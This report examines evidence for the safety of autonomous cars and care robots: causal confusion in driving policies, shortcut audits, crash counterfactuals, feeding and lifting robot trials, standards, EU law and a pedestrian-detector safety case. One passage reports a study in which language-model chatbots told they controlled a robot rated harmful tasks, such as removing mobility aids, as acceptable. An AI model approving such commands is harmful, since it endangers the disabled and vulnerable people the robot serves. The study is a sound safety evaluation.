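A recording of a car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds contains about 300 frames in which the car is stationary and the driver doesn't accelerate, followed by one in which the driver does. A policy that receives the car's speed can learn from this not to accelerate when the car is stationary. Codevilla, López and colleagues call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). They trained policies on recordings of an automated expert in the driving simulator CARLA, then tested them in towns with and without traffic. The table shows their results on empty streets.

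| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours of training data | Success, 100 hours | Ran out of time, 10 hours | Ran out of time, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same town and weather as in training | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New town | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

In the new town with new weather, ten times as much training data made the policy much worse, mainly because it ran out of time far more often. In the new town with familiar weather, more data helped slightly. Success also varied considerably between networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. Even so, Codevilla and colleagues found that the number of trials in which the car stood still until time ran out generally increased with the amount of training data.

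They partly remedied this by training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image as well as to drive. This encourages it to pick up visual cues such as traffic lights and open road. On empty streets in the new town and weather, the extra task raised success from 66% to 90%, but some cars still failed to restart.

### Planners since 2025

Newer end-to-end planners have similar weaknesses. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes planners that "drive by inertia": they rely on the car's current motion and fail when the situation requires something different. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a planner can achieve competitive results using only the car's motion and route.

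A common test, called open-loop testing, only compares the planned path with the path a human driver took. A car travelling at 15 m/s will usually be about 45 metres further along the road three seconds later, and a planner can predict this without seeing the road. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls a simulated car and has to deal with the results of its own decisions. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the drop in performance between the two tests to causal confusion. Its own method, which relies less on copying the expert's path, did better than earlier methods on the closed-loop Bench2Drive test but still succeeded only 48.64% of the time.

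An auditor can look for shortcuts in a finished planner without retraining it. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes detected road users one at a time from the planner's internal data and measures how far the planned path moves. It compares each road user's influence with a physical score for whether that road user could affect the car, based on its position, speed and type. It treats the planner's reliance on a road user as a shortcut if the influence is large but the score is low.

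In a test on a simulated planner programmed to brake for mailboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather, the audit found 89% of the cases in which the planner relied on these objects, and 95% of its warnings were correct. The audit was then applied to SparseDrive, a research planner, in 81 real scenes. Road users that could affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on average as those that couldn't. But in some scenes, an irrelevant road user moved the path as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant ones changed the open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

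The audit depends on its physical score, which can be wrong. A parked ice cream van can't move into the car's path, but a careful driver slows down near one because a child may run out from behind it. Guo and colleagues could classify that caution as a shortcut.

Chembu and colleagues, who tested driving models with causal questions, also had them plan a path for an altered scene, such as one where a green light had turned red. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest average error in the original scenes, 0.68 metres, but this rose to 2.90 metres when the question described an intervention. Some models barely changed their path, some swerved wildly, and others stopped by default. The test was harsh because only the text described the change, while the camera images still showed the original scene. A model that relies on its camera images when text contradicts them may be safer on the road.

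The same researchers compared four driving models with the general-purpose models they came from. Training for driving had lowered their scores on causal questions by 2 to 34 percentage points, so a large loss is not inevitable. The loss was smallest for a model whose training rewarded correct answers separately from driving.

Causal methods may also improve driving directly. *CRRL* (2026) reports that a policy travelled 83.0% farther and spent 83.3% less time stalled after training guided by a causal model. But the baseline was the same policy before this training, so more training of any kind could explain part of the gain.

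### Causal graphs for risk assessment

Safety assessors can use a causal model even if the car's software doesn't contain one. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) apply this idea to a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and list the events that could lead to it or follow from it. They then link each event to measurable conditions. For example, fog, rain and a low sun affect detection, while a wet surface affects braking.

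Next, they arrange the events in a fault tree and convert it into a Bayesian network, a graph in which each event has a probability that depends on its causes. Experts set the first probabilities, and developers can update them with data. While the car is operating, its software enters the current weather, light and speed into the network, which calculates how much confidence to place in the detector.

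A hypothetical example shows how such a graph works. The car fails to stop for a pedestrian if it misses them or brakes too late:

P(fails to stop) = 1 − [1 − P(miss)] × [1 − P(brakes too late)]

| | Clear and dry | Foggy and wet |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the pedestrian | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| The car brakes too late | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| The car fails to stop | 0.11% | 6.0% |

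The risk is about 54 times higher in fog, so the car could refuse to move until the fog clears. A purely statistical model could also make this prediction from the weather. The causal structure matters when the software calculates what would happen if the car drove more slowly, because the result depends on what speed affects.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance present their software as a proof of concept and don't measure whether it makes a car safer. Their example also shows how correlations can re-enter a causal analysis. They used simulated trips to learn the limits within which the car may operate. One learned rule, for heavy rain and speeds above 57 kilometres per hour, permits driving when the fog value is below about 2,615 but not when it is higher. Their table measures fog by visibility in metres, so the rule allows the car to drive in poor visibility but not in good visibility. This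 is probably an accident of the simulated data, and an engineer who read the rule would reject it.

### Replaying a crash with one change

Counterfactual crash reconstruction follows the same steps as the example of the car travelling at 16 m/s. Investigators work out the positions and speeds of everyone involved, change one thing, such as the driver, and simulate the crash again.

Waymo's researchers have simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with the company's software in place of the driver who started each crash and, separately, in place of a driver who had to respond. The responding role is the harder test. Software that replaces a driver who ran a red light, for example, avoids the crash by stopping at the light, without having to handle an emergency.

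Simulating past crashes with driving software in control can show how many the software would have avoided, but not how many new ones it might cause. If the software avoided 90 of 100 past crashes but caused 30 new ones over the same distance, the total would fall by 60%, not 90%. Researchers must also make assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

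Waymo's comparison of its car with a fully attentive driver after the Santa Monica crash is also a counterfactual. The company put the impact speed at under 6 miles per hour for its car and 14 for the hypothetical driver. If both braked at 7 m/s², the car must have started braking about 0.3 seconds before the driver would have.

The comparison changes the reaction time but leaves the initial speed at 17 miles per hour. One can also ask what would have happened at a lower speed. When braking at a constant rate, the distance covered is proportional to the drop in the square of the speed:

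17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9

With the same reaction and braking, the Waymo car would therefore have stopped before reaching the child if it had been travelling at 15.9 miles per hour or less. An attentive driver with a reaction time of half a second to one second would have stopped in time from about 13 miles per hour. This assumes that the child ran out when the car was the same distance away, and stopped in the same place.

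Waymo's claim about reaction time and the criticism that its car was going too fast for the conditions can therefore both be correct. A causal model can calculate the effect of changing the reaction time or the speed, but someone has to decide what speed a careful driver would have chosen near a school.

### The case for causal understanding

Marcus and Davis argue that a machine must understand causality to be reliable. Causal equations support this view because they can remain correct when conditions change. In the example of the slippery road, the equation for stopping distance still holds once a speed limit applies to everyone, although the statistical link between low speed and collisions does not.

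Agrell, Hafver and Pedersen (2018), in *AI + Safety*, make a similar case for DNV, a company that assesses industrial risks. Data on severe accidents is scarce because engineers work hard to prevent them, so a model based on data alone will be weakest where errors are most costly. They illustrate this with golf. Any number of recorded drives on Earth would not tell a statistical model how far a ball would travel on the Moon, but an equation for its flight would. For a ball that leaves the club at 75 m/s and an angle of 11 degrees, with no air resistance:

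distance = v² × sin(2 × angle) / gravity = 75² × sin(22°) / 1.62 ≈ 1,300 metres

Agrell and colleagues want to combine data-driven and physics-based models. They would use data to model random variation, such as in golfers' aim, and physics to model whatever follows known laws. Engineers could use detailed physical simulations to produce examples of accidents that have never happened, then train a fast statistical model on them for use in real time. The researchers also want training to penalise dangerous errors more heavily and predictions to include estimates of uncertainty.

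This position paper offers arguments rather than experimental results. Its approach suits the parts of driving that physics describes well, such as stopping distance on ice, which an engineer can calculate without waiting for a crash. But no equation predicts how a pedestrian in a foil blanket will look to a camera.

There is also a mathematical argument from De Haan and colleagues, who prove that, under certain assumptions, a policy that responds like the expert to every possible change in its inputs must rely on the same inputs as the expert. However, a car with a narrow operational design domain doesn't have to deal with every possible change. Relying on the same inputs as the expert is also a much weaker requirement than the one Marcus and Davis set. A network that brakes for pedestrians and ignores the dashboard could meet it without representing what a pedestrian is or why hitting one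 is harmful.

### The case against

If developers had to give a car a correct causal model, they often could not obtain one from recordings alone. A common test is whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous situation and action are known. De Haan and colleagues applied this test in MountainCar, measuring in bits how much each input revealed about the expert's action.

| Input | On its own | When the previous situation and action are known |
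|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Misleading input | 0.654 | 0.027 |

In the test, none of the inputs appeared to be a cause, and the misleading one came closest. The test failed because the car's position and speed follow from their previous values, so they add almost no new information. The same is true of much real driving. Guo and colleagues add that if a shortcut works in every training environment, statistics from the training data can't distinguish it from a true cause.

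Recordings also leave out what the driver was trying to achieve. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of one car following another. The data show how the driver accelerated and how the gap changed, but not how much the driver valued a larger gap, so they can't establish how good any other policy would be.

People or software can draw the causal graph instead, but they make mistakes. When Chembu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, draw graphs of 3,189 driving scenes, human reviewers had to correct 46% of the graphs. Most corrections changed whether the graph showed something as affecting the car. A later check of 365 questions based on the corrected graphs found errors in under 1%. Careful review can therefore produce good graphs, but it is too slow for decisions made while driving, such as when to brake.

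Identifying causes explicitly didn't guarantee better driving in Codevilla and colleagues' tests either. One system that first identifies things like traffic lights, an approach that in theory avoids the inertia problem, succeeded in only 25% of trials on empty streets in the new town and weather, compared with 90% for the best end-to-end network. Its designers may have left out some causes, and it couldn't recover from missed detections.

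Learned systems can also overcome causal confusion through practice. De Haan and colleagues tested GAIL, an existing method in which a network performs the task repeatedly and learns to behave like the expert. In Hopper, the misleading input did not significantly affect GAIL's results, even though it was given no causal graph. But it needed about 1,500 attempts, and it did no better than chance in the Atari games.

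Practice helps because it is a series of interventions. A policy that waits for its own brake light before braking will crash in a simulator, and training can then correct it. Adding more recordings, by contrast, made the inertia problem worse. But practice removes only the shortcuts that fail during practice. If every simulated school bus has working lights, a policy can still learn to ignore the stop arm.

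Waymo's low injury rate shows that a company can build a car that is safer than human drivers in some cities without publicly demonstrating that its networks understand causes. It doesn't show that causal knowledge is unnecessary, because engineers build that knowledge into the rest of the car when they use equations for braking and choose sensors according to how fog affects each one. The evidence supports a weaker requirement than Marcus and Davis propose. Someone has to know what causes harm and build the car accordingly, but a network inside it may not need to represent those causes.

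### Evidence that would decide the question

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls for causal and counterfactual tests because overall scores can hide shortcuts. To find out whether causal understanding is necessary, researchers would also have to compare systems that differ in little besides that understanding. They could give two driving systems the same sensors, recordings and simulator practice, and add an explicit causal model to only one. They would leave certain situations, such as stopped school buses, out of both systems' training, then stage them in a closed-loop test.

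Such a test is practical because failures would be common enough to count. If one system failed in 10% of the new situations and the other in 5%, about 430 encounters per system would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with more training data. If the purely learned system kept failing in new situations no matter how much data it was trained on, that would strongly support Marcus and Davis's view. If its failure rate fell to that of the other system, a built-in causal model would be one option among several.

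Researchers could also check whether models that do well on causal tests drive more safely. Chembu and colleagues' 13 models were too few to settle this. Researchers would need about 29 models to detect a moderate correlation of 0.5, and they would need to measure crashes in closed-loop driving instead of the distance from a recorded path.

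## Care robots

Care robots have to touch people, and many of those people can't push a robot away. There is far less evidence about these robots than about driverless cars. Most trials involve a few people over a few days, and no care robot has a record comparable to Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

### Robots in use and prototypes in 2026

| Task | In use | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Table-top arms such as Obi and Neater Eater | Arms that find the food and the user's mouth with cameras |
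| Lifting | Powered hoists and standing aids that a carer operates | Robots that pick a person up by themselves |
| Steadying | Powered leg frames, mainly in rehabilitation clinics | Walkers and frames that predict the user's next step with a learned model |
| Fetching | Delivery robots in hospitals | Robots that find and carry objects in a home |
| Company | Robot pets such as Paro, a mechanical seal | Mobile companions that also do physical tasks |

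The care machines in use leave most safety decisions to people. A carer using a hoist decides where the sling goes and when to lift. With the Obi feeding arm, a carer teaches the arm where to bring the spoon, and the user presses a switch to take a bite. Obi's safety record is therefore weak evidence about the safety of an arm that uses a neural network to find the user's mouth.

Lifting robots have made the least progress. Robear, a bear-shaped robot that the Japanese institute RIKEN presented in 2015, could lift a person from a bed but never went beyond the laboratory. Hug, a simpler standing aid, is on sale in Japan. During fieldwork in a Japanese nursing home, the anthropologist James Wright found that staff stopped using Hug within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long.

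### Trials of feeding robots

In *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device*, Fairman, Osal and colleagues (2026) lent the newest version of Obi for a week to people with severe impairments in both arms. Fifty people enrolled and 42 completed the surveys: 15 users, 14 carers and 13 professionals such as occupational therapists. The users' average difficulty in feeding themselves fell from 3.80 to 0.60, on a scale where higher numbers mean greater difficulty. Nobody reported an injury or a malfunction, though some people said the spoon often came up empty.

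The manufacturer sponsored the trial, which had no control group, and nobody had validated the difficulty scale. The trial was also too small to establish safety. Each user ate at least five meals with the robot, or 75 in total. By the earlier formula, n = 3.0 / λ, 75 meals without an injury show with 95% confidence only that injuries happen in fewer than one meal in 25. A user eating three meals a day could still be injured about every eight days.

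Obi is probably much safer than that. Fairman and colleagues note that major regulatory databases contain no reports of injuries from it, despite wide use. But those databases don't count the meals people eat without injury, so they can't be used to calculate an injury rate.

The trial excluded people who couldn't give informed consent and people whose cognitive impairments would have prevented meaningful participation. There are good ethical reasons for this, but it leaves out some of the people least able to stop a robot that is doing something wrong.

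Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested a more autonomous arm in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*. Five participants and a community researcher, all with motor impairments, each used it to eat a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. The University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) reports that the arm picked up main dishes about 80% of the time. The community researcher, Jonathan Ko, then used it for ten meals over five days at home, where the varied conditions made it work less well.

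An 80% success rate is good enough for picking up food. If a meal takes 30 bites, the arm needs about 38 attempts, and each miss delays the meal by a few seconds. Moving a fork towards someone's face needs far greater reliability, because an error could injure them. Feeding therefore involves both of Varshney and Alemzadeh's types of application, and a single success rate for the whole meal would not distinguish between them.

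Some newer systems let users change the robot's behaviour in their own words. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) presents an arm that feeds people, gives them drinks and wipes their mouths. A language model turns each spoken or typed request into a change to a behaviour tree, a structured plan of the robot's steps. Engineers can check the tree because they can limit which changes the language model may make. Two community researchers tested the system at home. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes a study in which 11 older adults controlled an Obi through a language model.

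Users also differ in when they want the next bite. *WAFFLE* (2025) predicts this from wearable sensors and lets each user set how readily the robot moves forward. Two people with motor impairments tried it at home. One, whose spinal cord injury limits his head and neck movement, used the least assertive of five settings, while the other chose the most assertive, so a setting halfway between might not have suited either of them. In an earlier phase of the study, participants opened their mouths before the robot had finished moving, and the system wrongly treated this as a signal to stop.

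Tests with healthy volunteers provide little evidence about how a feeding robot will work for people who can't lean back from a badly aimed spoon. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), nine healthy students aged 22 to 29 each completed 60 feeds with a robot. Henry Evans, who has severe motor impairments, also tested it in his home.

### Unfamiliar homes

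A robot that fetches and tidies has to cope with much more variety than a feeding arm. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence had its model π0.5 clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Performance improved with the number of training homes, and with about 100 it was close to that of a model trained on data from the test homes. This suggests that varied training data can greatly reduce the effects of distribution shift, but the robot still made mistakes.

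Long tasks are harder because an early error can spoil every later step. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Newer models may do considerably better, but even 99% would be far too low for a robot that lifts people.

### Eight transfers a day

Suppose someone needs a robot's help with eight transfers a day, such as moving from bed to chair, and the robot succeeds 99% of the time:

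8 transfers × 0.01 = 0.08 failures a day, or one every 12.5 days

Nobody should use this robot if a failure means a fall. If its developer instead aimed for fewer than one failure in 100,000 transfers, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 transfers without a failure.

| Robots in the trial | Time needed for 300,000 transfers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 103 years |
| 10 | 10 years |
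| 100 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks |

A fleet of 1,000 robots could finish the trial quickly, but the developer would first have to justify using unproven robots to lift frail people. A carer could stand by to catch anyone who slips, but the trial would then measure the robot and the carer together, as Tesla's figures for supervised driving measure the software and the driver together.

Even at the target of one failure in 100,000 transfers, a fleet of 1,000 robots would have a failure every 12.5 days. The harm would depend on what counted as a failure, since a strap that slips while the person is still lying on the bed is much less dangerous than a fall. As with driverless cars, it would be better to set a target for serious injuries and derive the component requirements from it.

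There is no good human benchmark for that target. Care homes record falls and injuries, but they don't usually count transfers, so nobody can calculate a reliable injury rate per transfer. Researchers could create a benchmark by counting transfers in a sample of homes. Suppose they found that human carers injured someone once in 50,000 transfers, and a developer wanted to show that its robot was 20% safer. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives:

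n = 0.8 × 50,000 × (1.645 / 0.2)² ≈ 2.7 million transfers

This would take 1,000 robots about 11 months, and the robot would have only an even chance of passing.

Care robots may also need to be compared with the care people would otherwise receive, rather than with a skilled carer. *Adaptive Feeding Robot With Multisensor Feedback and Predictive Control* notes that many people over 75 in the UK live alone and receive only brief daily visits, which can lead to malnutrition. For them, a clumsy feeding robot may be a clear improvement on a missed meal. The argument is weaker for an unreliable lifting robot, because a fall can break a hip and waiting in bed for a carer is usually less dangerous.

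### Stopping in mid-lift

A driverless car can often reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over. For a lifting robot, the safest response to a fault changes during the lift.

| Stage | If the robot simply stops | A better response |
|---|---|---|
| The arms are under the person, whose weight is still on the bed | Little danger at first | Withdraw the arms slowly |
| The person is above the bed | The arms may press on the chest and restrict breathing | Lower the person onto the bed |
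| The person is between bed and chair | There is nothing underneath to lower them onto | Continue to the nearer surface |
| The person is half standing | Their legs may give way | Keep supporting them and call a carer |

Each of these responses needs power, working sensors and a correct estimate of the stage the robot has reached. In a Simplex design, the safe controller would therefore be almost as complicated as the controller it replaces. Engineers would also have to define the recoverable states for both the robot and the person, but they can't write equations for someone who faints or grabs the bed rail as they can for a mechanical arm.

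An emergency stop button does little to protect someone who can't reach it or doesn't understand it. A monitor could detect signs of distress instead, but if false alarms interrupted one transfer in 50, a person who needed eight a day would be stopped mid-lift about once every six days.

### ISO 13482

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is the main international safety standard for robots that work around people outside factories. Its original title included the phrase "personal care robots", but it doesn't apply to robots sold as medical devices. It therefore doesn't cover Obi, which is a medical device in both the United States and Europe.

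ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the second edition, covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots. Under most of its sections on individual hazards, designers should first remove the hazard through design, then add safeguards, and then tell users about the remaining danger. Many sections also require verification and validation. The hazards include tipping over while carrying a load, collisions and wrong autonomous decisions. For wearable robots, they also include forcing a joint beyond its natural range and moving out of step with the wearer.

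Manufacturers must also decide how reliable each safety function, such as stopping or limiting force, has to be. Under the draft, this depends on how severe the possible injury is, how probable it is, and whether it can be avoided, much as ISO 26262 considers whether a driver could keep control. For people who can't move, the designer should assume they can't avoid injury, which raises the required reliability. According to the draft, figures in some of the standards it cites may not suit elderly people or children.

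The 2014 edition requires that wrong decisions by a robot cause no unacceptable risk. Manufacturers can achieve this by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the effects of a wrong one. The second method is usually easier to justify for a neural network.

ISO registered the final draft of the revised ISO 13482 for formal approval on 24 July 2025. Its status page still showed the draft in the approval phase in June 2026, so the 2014 edition remained in force then. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar advertisement from the testing company Intertek, already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026". The ISO page is more reliable for the international standard, though European publication may follow a different timetable.

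### Limits on force and pressure

The best-known contact limits come from factories where people work alongside robots. A 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, listed them by body part. OEM Magazine reports that the latest revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, incorporates that specification. The 2016 force limits include the following, in newtons (10 N is roughly the weight of a litre of water).

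| Body part | Steady force | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | Not permitted |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N |

Pressure has separate limits because a narrow edge can injure someone with a force that would be harmless from a flat pad. Researchers based the pressure limits on tests in which 100 healthy adults reported when contact began to hurt. Frail people may have thin skin or brittle bones, and someone with nerve damage may feel no pain before an injury.

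Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit with a simple model in which the body acts as a spring:

maximum speed = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/(mass of body part) + 1/(moving mass of robot)

Here F is the force limit and k the stiffness of the body part. The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the moving parts of the robot have an effective mass of 15 kilograms, μ is about 10.9 kilograms, and the speed limit is:

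280 / √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 metres per second

If a frail person can tolerate only half the force, the speed limit also halves, to 0.27 metres per second.

These limits suit robots that bump into people by accident better than robots that must touch them. Lifting a 60-kilogram person takes about 590 newtons, well above every limit in the table. Spread over 1,500 square centimetres, that force produces a pressure of only 0.4 newtons per square centimetre, which is harmless on most parts of the body. The designer of a lifting robot therefore has to control where the force acts as well as how large it is.

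### Gentle but wrong

A care robot can stay within its limits on contact force and still hand someone the wrong medicine. If it delivers four doses a day and chooses the right one 99% of the time, it will deliver a wrong dose about once every 25 days.

A care robot can reduce the risk of delivering the wrong medicine by scanning a barcode on each package and releasing it only if it matches the prescription. If the robot picks the wrong package one time in 100, and the scanner wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of those, a wrong package gets through once in a million deliveries. This assumes that the robot and the scanner both use correct information. If a pharmacist puts the wrong label on a package, or the robot takes the right medicine to the wrong person, the scanner will not detect the error.

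Language models broaden this problem because they let people ask robots for almost anything. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* describes a study by Andrew Hundt and colleagues, who found that every model they tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The researchers told four chatbots, in versions available in December 2023, that they were controlling a robot, then asked them to rate tasks as acceptable or unacceptable and as feasible or impossible. Thirty-one of the tasks were harmful, and the researchers also considered four of these impossible, such as sorting people by whether they are criminals.

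| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns combine answers from more than one version of the questions, so a chatbot could fail the same impossible task twice. All four chatbots accepted the task of taking mobility aids away from their users, which was the only harmful task Copilot accepted. Wording also affected the answers, as all four rejected "sexual predation" but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

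The ratings of acceptability are stronger evidence than the ratings of feasibility, because a model that calls a harmful task feasible may be right about what a robot can do. Moving a wheelchair can also be harmless, for example if its user is in bed and has asked for more space. But the researchers' instruction mentioned no permission, and a care robot should ask before moving something a person needs to get around.

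The study involved no physical robot, and later models may reject many of these requests. Hundt and colleagues considered a model unsafe if it failed even once, as engineers would ground a new aircraft after a critical part failed in an early test. A single failure is a sensible reason to stop and investigate, but passing every test would be only weak evidence of safety. If the 31 harmful tasks were a random sample of harmful requests, a model that rejected them all could still accept almost one in ten harmful requests. King's College London says the researchers want independent safety certification, similar to that in aviation or medicine.

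In a test of how models treat personal information, GPT-3.5 was asked which facial expression a robot should show for blind and paralysed people, and it chose sadness. A person with a disability might find this insulting every day, and limiting the robot's force would not prevent it.

### Checking the rules of a home robot

Engineers can verify explicit rules, which can prevent some wrong actions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes Care-O-bot, a domestic assistant whose rules researchers have verified. The robot works in a test house where sensors monitor the rooms and the occupants' activities. Its high-level rules combine simple actions, such as moving, speaking and showing a light, into behaviours. Users can create new behaviours from the same actions.

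A care robot's rules need checking because one can block another. For example, one rule might tell the robot to remind the user to take medicine at 5 p.m., while a higher-priority rule tells it to go to the front door whenever someone rings. A model checker could find a sequence in which repeated rings postpone the reminder indefinitely, and the user could then add a time limit. Checking the revised rules could prove that the robot gives the reminder if its clock and speaker work, but not that the user hears it or takes the right pill.

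Robots also rely on uncertain sensors when they hand over objects. The same report describes BERT 2, a robot that passes table legs to a person assembling a table. It should release a leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all correct. Researchers checked the robot using formal verification and other methods, including simulation-based testing. These conditions might need to change in a care home, where a person with poor sight may not look at the object and someone with a tremor may not hold it steadily. A rule that suits factory workers could prevent the robot from letting go, but if engineers relaxed it too much, the robot could drop a hot drink.

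### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions, such as detecting a person and stopping the machine. Manufacturers must have an independent body assess these systems.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could develop as the system changes its behaviour within its intended limits. Learning must not lead the machine to act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year in case the authorities ask for it. These requirements suit a lifting robot that adjusts to its user's body over time.

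It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it. Such a network could still have all the weaknesses that held-out accuracy does not reveal. Because the rule concerns safety functions, a manufacturer could also put a simple force limiter around a network that chooses medicines and argue that only the limiter performs a safety function. The manufacturer would still have a general duty to assess the risks of the choice of medicine, but might avoid the stricter independent assessment.

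The AI Act, as passed in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under certain EU laws, including the machinery rules. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. If a system continues to learn after sale, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence its later training. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Robot makers may eventually have to meet some of them under the Machinery Regulation instead, because lawmakers have tried to reduce overlap between the two laws.

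Neither law sets a maximum failure rate. A manufacturer still has to choose a target, such as one failure in 100,000 transfers, and persuade an assessor that the target is strict enough and that the robot meets it.

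## Safety cases, technical standards and approval

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A manufacturer that wants an assessor to accept its car or robot has to explain in the safety case how its road miles, simulations, proofs and safeguards together support that claim. Nuclear and railway engineers have written safety cases for decades, and in 2026 the United Nations adopted rules that require them for driverless vehicles.

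### Claims, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a fact or result that people can trust, such as a test report. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Developers usually break a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe in Phoenix", into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence.

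A case also rests on assumptions, which the developer accepts without proof. A reason to doubt any part of the case is called a defeater. Suppose a developer claims that a detector finds at least 99% of pedestrians in daylight, because it found 9,990 out of 10,000 in a test. If it then misses 50 of the next 1,000 pedestrians it encounters, the claim is probably false. If all the test images turn out to come from one street, the claim may still be true, but the test no longer supports it.

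### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its developers also published the software and data.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that don't resemble the training data. If the detection also passes a simple check of physical plausibility, the car brakes as hard as it can.

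SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately easy. It covers rural roads in clear daylight at up to 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The developers identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, though the driver can still brake, or it may brake for something harmless, such as a traffic cone, and the driver can't prevent that.

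The table shows how the component performed on the final test images.

| Measure | Limit in the test report | Without the anomaly detector | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 metres | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
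| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

A small safety case modelled on SMIRK's could start with the claim that, in this domain, the car brakes for pedestrians in its path and for nothing else. That claim depends on five narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are strict enough | A hazard workshop and a formal inspection by the project's partners | Nobody derived the limits from an acceptable rate of injuries |
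| The test images represent the domain | Scripts that vary each pedestrian's speed, angle and distance | The images show only three people, all computer-generated |
| The network finds pedestrians | Results on 208,884 images | With the anomaly detector, it finds only 78% of partly hidden pedestrians |
| The car doesn't brake for harmless objects | The anomaly detector rejected every test object that wasn't a person | The only such objects were cubes and pyramids |
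| The whole system brakes in time | 25 staged encounters, each repeated with random variations | 50 encounters are too few to show that failures are rare |

The safety case for SMIRK is weakest where it connects the test images to people on real roads. The final test has more than 200,000 images, but the only people in them are a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker, each moving along the same 616 paths. The training images show three other people. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real car, and a developer who wanted to do so would have to collect new evidence for almost every claim in the case.

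Even these few figures expose a problem. The anomaly detector reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the road worker, probably because nobody in the training images wore clothes like his. If he appears in about a third of the images within 50 metres, as the child does, the system misses him in roughly 8% of them:

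2,600 misses / 30,700 images ≈ 8.5%

That is above the 7% limit, which the system meets only on average. Borg and colleagues published a separate check for children, whom they considered the hardest group. They published none for the road worker, whose clothes have much the same effect as the foil blanket in the earlier example.

In SMIRK, missing more pedestrians may be acceptable if it reduces false alarms, because a driver is watching the road. The same design could be far more dangerous in a Level 4 car, so the developer could not reuse this part of the safety case.

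The limits are also open to question. The 93% figure comes from a worked example in the guide that the developers followed, whereas Pai started with an acceptable failure rate for the aircraft and worked back to a limit for the network. SMIRK's written requirements allow two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the test report applies a limit of 3%. The complete component's rate is 2.3%, which meets the report's limit but not the written requirement.

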